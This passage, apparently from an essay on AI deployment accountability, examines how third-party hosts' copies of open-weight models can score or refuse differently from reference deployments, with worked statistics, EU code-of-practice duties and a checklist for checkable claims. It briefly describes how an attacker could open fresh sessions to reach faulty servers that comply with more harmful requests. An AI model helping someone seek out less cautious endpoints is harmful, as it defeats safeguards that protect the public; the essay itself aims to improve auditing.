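Running the weights on one's own servers avoids that problem. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and still found it about eight months behind the leading American models, although it looked about level with them on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. An unnoticed fault in CAISI's set-up could explain some of the gap on tasks that need tools. A fault is less likely to explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that models usually solve without tools, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

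In its index of overall ability, which covers 264 models, Epoch AI keeps only the highest score when it has several for one model on one benchmark, from different hosts or levels of effort. It combines scores only for models with the same name and release date, so it treats a host as a setting and a new dated version as a different model. Keeping the highest score suits Epoch's stated aim of capturing the upper end of each model's abilities. The rule also discards most results from broken endpoints, unless every available endpoint is broken.

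The highest score is also partly luck. Suppose ten hosts serve a model equally well and each host's average score has a random error of 1.5 points. The best of the ten scores will, on average, be about 2.3 points above the model's true score. With four hosts, the excess is about 1.5 points. If evaluators test popular models on more hosts, those models therefore get a slightly larger boost than obscure ones.

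Taking the best score across hosts would be a mistake for refusals. The highest refusal rate among ten hosts describes the most cautious endpoint, but a person with harmful intentions will look for the least cautious one. A customer who has already chosen a host needs the rate for that endpoint, and the best and worst rates from other hosts are of little use.

### An average over two routes

Even one endpoint may not have a single failure rate. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful requests when a host serves it properly, and with 5% on a faulty group of servers that receives 16% of the traffic. The overall rate is

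$$0.84 \times 1\% + 0.16 \times 5\% = 1.64\%$$

If the router picks a server separately for each request, every user faces the 1.64% rate. If it keeps users on the same servers, as Anthropic's tended to do in 2025, 84% of users face a rate of 1% and the other 16% face a rate of 5%. Over 20 harmful requests, a user on the healthy servers would have an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a user on the faulty servers would have a 64% chance. A host that promised an overall rate below 2% would keep its promise even though nearly one user in six got harmful answers at five times the normal rate.

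An auditor could easily miss this fault. A thousand requests spread over all the servers would produce about 16 failures, compared with 10 for a healthy service. If the auditor flagged any service with 16 or more failures, they would wrongly flag a healthy one about one time in 20 and still miss the fault more than 40% of the time.

With sticky routing, a thousand requests in one session would most likely reach only healthy servers and show nothing unusual. If they reached the faulty servers, about 50 would fail, which would be hard to miss. Starting new sessions therefore helps more than sending extra requests in the old one. After ten sessions there is still a 17% chance that none has reached the faulty servers, and after 20 the chance is 3%. An attacker could find the faulty servers the same way.

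### The developer's share of responsibility

Developers have good reasons not to vouch for other companies' services. Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, it could not withdraw access or add safeguards to other people's copies. A developer cannot see a host's logs or learn of its software updates, and any list of approved endpoints could be out of date within days. Developers also compete with the hosts they would be judging. As OpenAI writes, other companies will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe.

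But a developer can test how its model behaves under different serving conditions without vouching for any particular host. OpenAI argues that safety tests for an open model should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party might modify it, and it did the compute-intensive retraining that this required. The same reasoning supports testing the changes that ordinary hosts make, such as a different engine, an 8-bit KV cache or a lower default reasoning effort. These changes are more predictable than an attack and take much less compute to test. Kimi's test suite for hosts takes 240 chip-hours, while OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million. Running a suite of that size on 50 set-ups would take under 1% as many chip-hours as the training.

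The developer is also the only party that knows for certain how the model should behave, and some faults are the developer's own, like the errors in Kimi K2's template. Kimi argues for testing hosts because quality becomes harder to control as a model's weights become more open and its distribution more varied. Kimi's published reference scores would be more useful with a range of acceptable scores, since a host could then tell whether a shortfall of one point needed fixing.

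It therefore seems reasonable to expect developers to test a few common set-ups and publish a tolerance for each important result, including refusals. For example, a developer might state that the refusal rate stays within one percentage point of the reference on two named engines and with an 8-bit KV cache, and that it has not tested 4-bit activations. The developer would be promising nothing about any host, but a host could check whether the safety results covered its set-up.

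The European Union's AI Act similarly places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Under a recital in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign the code recognise that their risk assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs. These are included because they can affect how well safety measures work. The recital does not mention quantization, but a 4-bit copy made to fit a model on fewer chips is surely foreseeable.

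A recital normally helps people interpret the code's commitments and does not add to them. But some of the commitments could also apply to serving. Signatories agree to monitor a model after release and to keep evaluating it throughout its life, at points they can define by user access or by the computing power used to run it. They must also review their safety framework if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for instance because safeguards have become materially less effective. A developer would have a strong reason to reassess the risk if it learned that popular hosts' copies of its model refused far fewer harmful requests.

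The public might never see the result. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, but they publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks. The chapter's commitments apply to companies that provide models, so a company that only runs someone else's model would generally have no duties under it.

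### The host's share

Only the host knows which files, software and settings it is currently using, so the host has to disclose them and test the live service. Its responsibility is clearest when it uses the developer's scores to sell its own endpoint. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview*, part of its API documentation, lists scores of 95.8% and 92.1% on the 2024 AIME for the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's model card gives the same figures, so NVIDIA most likely copied them. NVIDIA can fairly cite them as OpenAI's results, but a customer could easily mistake them for measurements of NVIDIA's own service.

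A host that wants to rely on a developer's results can run a few of the developer's tests on its own endpoint and publish the scores beside the originals. This matters even more for safety results than for mathematics, because customers will quickly notice an endpoint that cannot do arithmetic but may not notice one that refuses slightly too few requests until someone has misused it.

### What a checkable claim would state

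A claim about a served model is checkable if another person could repeat the test and find out that the claim is wrong. For that, it would have to include:

- the exact weights, identified by a hash of the files where the weights are public;
- the number formats of the weights, activations and KV cache, both in storage and in computation, since NVIDIA notes that the reference software for gpt-oss converts the 4-bit weights to 16 bits before using them;
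- the engine and its version, the type of chip, and any speculative decoding;
- the chat template, the system prompt, and the parsers for reasoning and tool calls;
- the reasoning effort, temperature, top-p and output limit, and whether these are the customer's defaults;
- any filters or fallback models that were active;
- the host, the address and the dates, and whether the requests took the same route as customers' requests;
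- the test and its version, any agent program, the number of questions, repeats and sessions, and the treatment of failed requests;
- the score with its uncertainty, the score of a reference deployment on the same test, and the difference that would count as a fault.

CAISI's description of its GLM-5.2 tests covers perhaps half of this list and is the best of those in the table above. For closed models, the developer would have to supply most of the details, and unless the developer offered attestation, outsiders would still have to trust its word about which weights were used.

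A host's claim about refusals might read: "Between 2 and 4 November we sent 2,000 harmful requests to our public endpoint in 40 separate sessions, at the default settings. The model refused 97.0%, give or take 0.7 points, and our reference deployment refused 97.4%. The refusal rate was at least 90% in every session. We will treat an overall rate below 95% as a fault." If the host also published the set-up and the requests, a customer could repeat the test. A customer who measured 93% a month later would have good evidence that something had changed, and could ask the host to investigate.
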